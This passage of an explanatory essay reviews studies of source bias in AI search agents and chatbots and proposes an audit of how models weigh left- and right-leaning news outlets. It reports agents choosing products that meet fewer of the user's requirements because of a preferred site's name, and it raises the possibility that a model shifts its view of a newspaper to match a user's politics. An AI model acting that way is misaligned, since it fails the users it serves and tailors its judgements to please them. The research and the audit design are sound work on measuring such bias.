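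### Agents that search and choose

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied source preference in 12 models that ran their own searches for products, accommodation or academic papers. None of these tasks involved news, but they let the researchers check how well each result met the user's requirements. Another model judged this without seeing the source, and human annotators confirmed a sample of its judgements. The researchers also rotated each list of results so that every item appeared in every position.

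All 12 models preferred some websites and avoided others when the items met the same requirements. When an item from a preferred site met one requirement fewer than an item from a disfavoured site, agents that selected only one of the two chose the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and tasks). They chose the worse item 2% of the time when the better one came from the preferred site, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

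The researchers also swapped the source names shown on equally good items. Models chose an item 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points more often under a preferred name than under a disfavoured one, depending on the model and the task. In the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences, so developers shouldn't expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

Song and colleagues tested two possible causes. One is a shortcut the model learns in training. They trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of answers, each with a better and a worse product choice, and attached invented shop names to the products. When one shop supplied the better product in 80% of the pairs, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when both products were equally good. When it supplied the better product in half the pairs, they chose it about half the time. Balanced training of this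 kind also reduced the models' existing preference for Amazon over other shops from 54–63% to about 50%.

The other possible cause is missing information. If a user asked for a low price and the search result didn't give one, the agents guessed from the shop's reputation. Adding the same acceptable price to both products reduced the preferred shop's share of choices by 3 to 28 points across all five models tested. Telling the agents that the source had no relation to the price changed almost nothing. Telling them that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap reduced the preferred shop's share by 7 to 23 points.

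That last remedy would be a bad one for news, because telling a model that a particular right-wing website is usually accurate would raise the website's share whether or not that was true. It would be better to give the model the evidence it lacks, such as the court filing or the data behind a story, so that it can judge the claim itself.

Developers should balance training examples between left-wing and right-wing outlets of similar measured accuracy, and leave the differences between accurate and inaccurate outlets in place. If graders prefer answers that cite left-leaning newspapers because those answers are more accurate, the model may learn to trust the newspapers even when they are wrong. But making every outlet supply the better answer equally often would teach the model that a hoax site is as reliable as a news agency.

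### Which websites AI search cites

Citations show what users see, but they are harder to interpret than label swaps. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares the results of 55,936 queries put to Google, Bing and six AI search services. AI answers cited 4.3 pages on average, while a first page of ordinary results listed 10.3. Of all the domains in the study, 37% appeared only in the AI answers. ChatGPT cited Reuters and the Associated Press relatively more often than Google or Bing listed them. 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's had no citations.

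Among cited sites that Media Bias Fact Check rates, Wikipedia accounted for 32% of appearances overall and 41% of those in Gemini. Wikipedia editors' decisions about sources therefore reach many people who never open the encyclopedia. Wikipedia's credibility score of −0.9, on the study's scale from −10 to 10, helped put Gemini last for credibility. Bing came first, partly because 28% of its rated links went to bing.com, which has a high score. These averages are poor evidence of which service finds more accurate news.

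All eight services, including the two ordinary search engines, cited sites that lean left on average, so the language models didn't introduce the whole lean. Some of it could come from the questions, the web, or where Media Bias Fact Check places the political centre.

In *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025), researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to use ten selected outlets. ChatGPT and Claude mostly cited The Washington Post, The New York Times and CNN, and rarely cited the Washington Examiner, the New York Post or Fox News. Gemini went outside the list for 99.4% of its citations, so the test can't show much about its preferences among the ten.

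A model's citations also depend on which sites it can access. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the American foreign policy think tank FDD, argues that AI services often send users to state media because those sites are free, while prominent Western outlets use paywalls and block AI crawlers. A model may therefore cite a government broadcaster because it trusts it or because nothing else was available. To tell which, an auditor needs to see all the pages the search returned as well as the ones the model cited.

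### When a preference is a mistake

Khan and colleagues also asked models to recommend research papers. The models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for medical papers and 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. This large difference is sensible. A preference for left-leaning or centrist news outlets could be sensible too, if those outlets make fewer errors.

Bayes' rule shows how strong a preference a difference in accuracy would justify. Suppose two outlets contradict each other, exactly one is right, and both versions were equally plausible beforehand. If 5% of the left-leaning outlet's claims are false and 10% of the right-leaning outlet's are, the odds that the left-leaning outlet is right are 95/5 to 90/10, or 19 to 9. A well-informed model would therefore give the left-leaning outlet's version a probability of 68%. A model that gave it 85% would trust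 that outlet too much, and one that gave it 50% would trust it too little.

Forced choices exaggerate differences in how much a model trusts its sources. A model that assigns one outlet a 68% chance of being right should choose it every time, so a small difference in accuracy can produce a 100% preference. Auditors should therefore record the model's probabilities where they can.

The news audits of Khan, Dai and their colleagues show that outlets' names influence models, often in favour of the left and centre. They can't show whether the influence is too strong, because they didn't measure the articles' accuracy. The agents that Song and colleagues tested clearly made mistakes, since they chose products that met fewer of the user's requirements.

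The distinction also matters to anyone who sells AI to the US government. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directed agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool, and developers shouldn't deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put these principles into their contracts. Both texts may have changed since then.

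Neither principle requires a model to trust left-wing and right-wing outlets equally. A model that trusted them equally despite a large difference in accuracy would arguably fail the first principle. A vendor whose model prefers one side's outlets would need evidence that the preference matches a difference in accuracy.

### An audit that a reader could run

A quick version of the test uses invented outlets and needs no fact-checking. The tester writes 400 pairs of statements that conflict on a neutral detail, such as whether a town council passed its budget by 7 votes to 4 or 8 to 3. The tester attributes one statement to a left-leaning outlet and the other to a right-leaning one, and tells the model that checkers found 5% of each outlet's claims to be false. Each pair is run four times, so that each statement appears under each label in each position. On average, the model should give the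 two outlets' statements equal probability. If it favors one outlet, it is applying a stricter standard to the other. A pass is weaker evidence of fairness than a failure is of bias, because the question is obviously a test of fairness and the model may treat real newspapers differently.

The full version uses real outlets:

1. Sample: Choose 20 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning outlets, both famous and obscure. Take their lean from data on their audiences, not from a company that also rates reliability.
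2. Accuracy check: Have a politically balanced team check 100 random factual claims from each outlet without seeing its name. That makes 2,000 claims per side.
3. Swaps: Pair each left-leaning outlet with a right-leaning one of similar size. Write 80 pairs of conflicting statements about invented events for each pair of outlets, and run them in the same four ways, for 6,400 prompts in total. Record the probability that the model gives to the version with the left-leaning outlet's name.
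4. Benchmark: Calculate the probability that the error rates justify. If 6% of the left's claims and 8% of the right's are false, the odds are 94/6 to 92/8, and a fair model would average about 58%.
5. Pass criterion: The model passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap between its average and the benchmark lies within 10 points either way. It fails if the whole interval lies outside that range. Otherwise the result is undecided, and the team has to check more claims.

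In this example, the interval extends about 6.5 points on either side of the measured gap, so the model would pass with an average between about 54% and 61%, and fail above 74% or below 41%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the accuracy check, because running more prompts is much easier than checking more claims. Claims from one newsroom aren't independent, so the team should calculate the real, somewhat wider interval by resampling whole outlets. The 10-point limit is a judgement, and the team should set it before seeing any results. The team shouldn't pass a model merely because the gap isn't statistically significant, since almost any model would then pass a small enough audit.

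If both sides were equally accurate, a model that ignored sources would pass this test. The team should also pair accurate outlets with inaccurate ones from the same side. It can use half of the checked claims to pick the outlets and the other half to measure their error rates, so that outlets that did well by luck don't look more accurate than they are. The model should favour the accurate outlets on both sides. If it gives accurate left-wing outlets 80% against poor left-wing ones, but accurate right-wing outlets only 55% against equally poor right-wing ones, it distinguishes accurate outlets from poor ones much better on the left than on the right.

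The team should repeat a few hundred of the prompts with web addresses and social media handles, including some imitations, in place of the sources' names. It should also repeat them with a user who mentions supporting a political party. A model that passes with full names may still trust a lookalike address, or change its assessment of a newspaper to match the user's politics.
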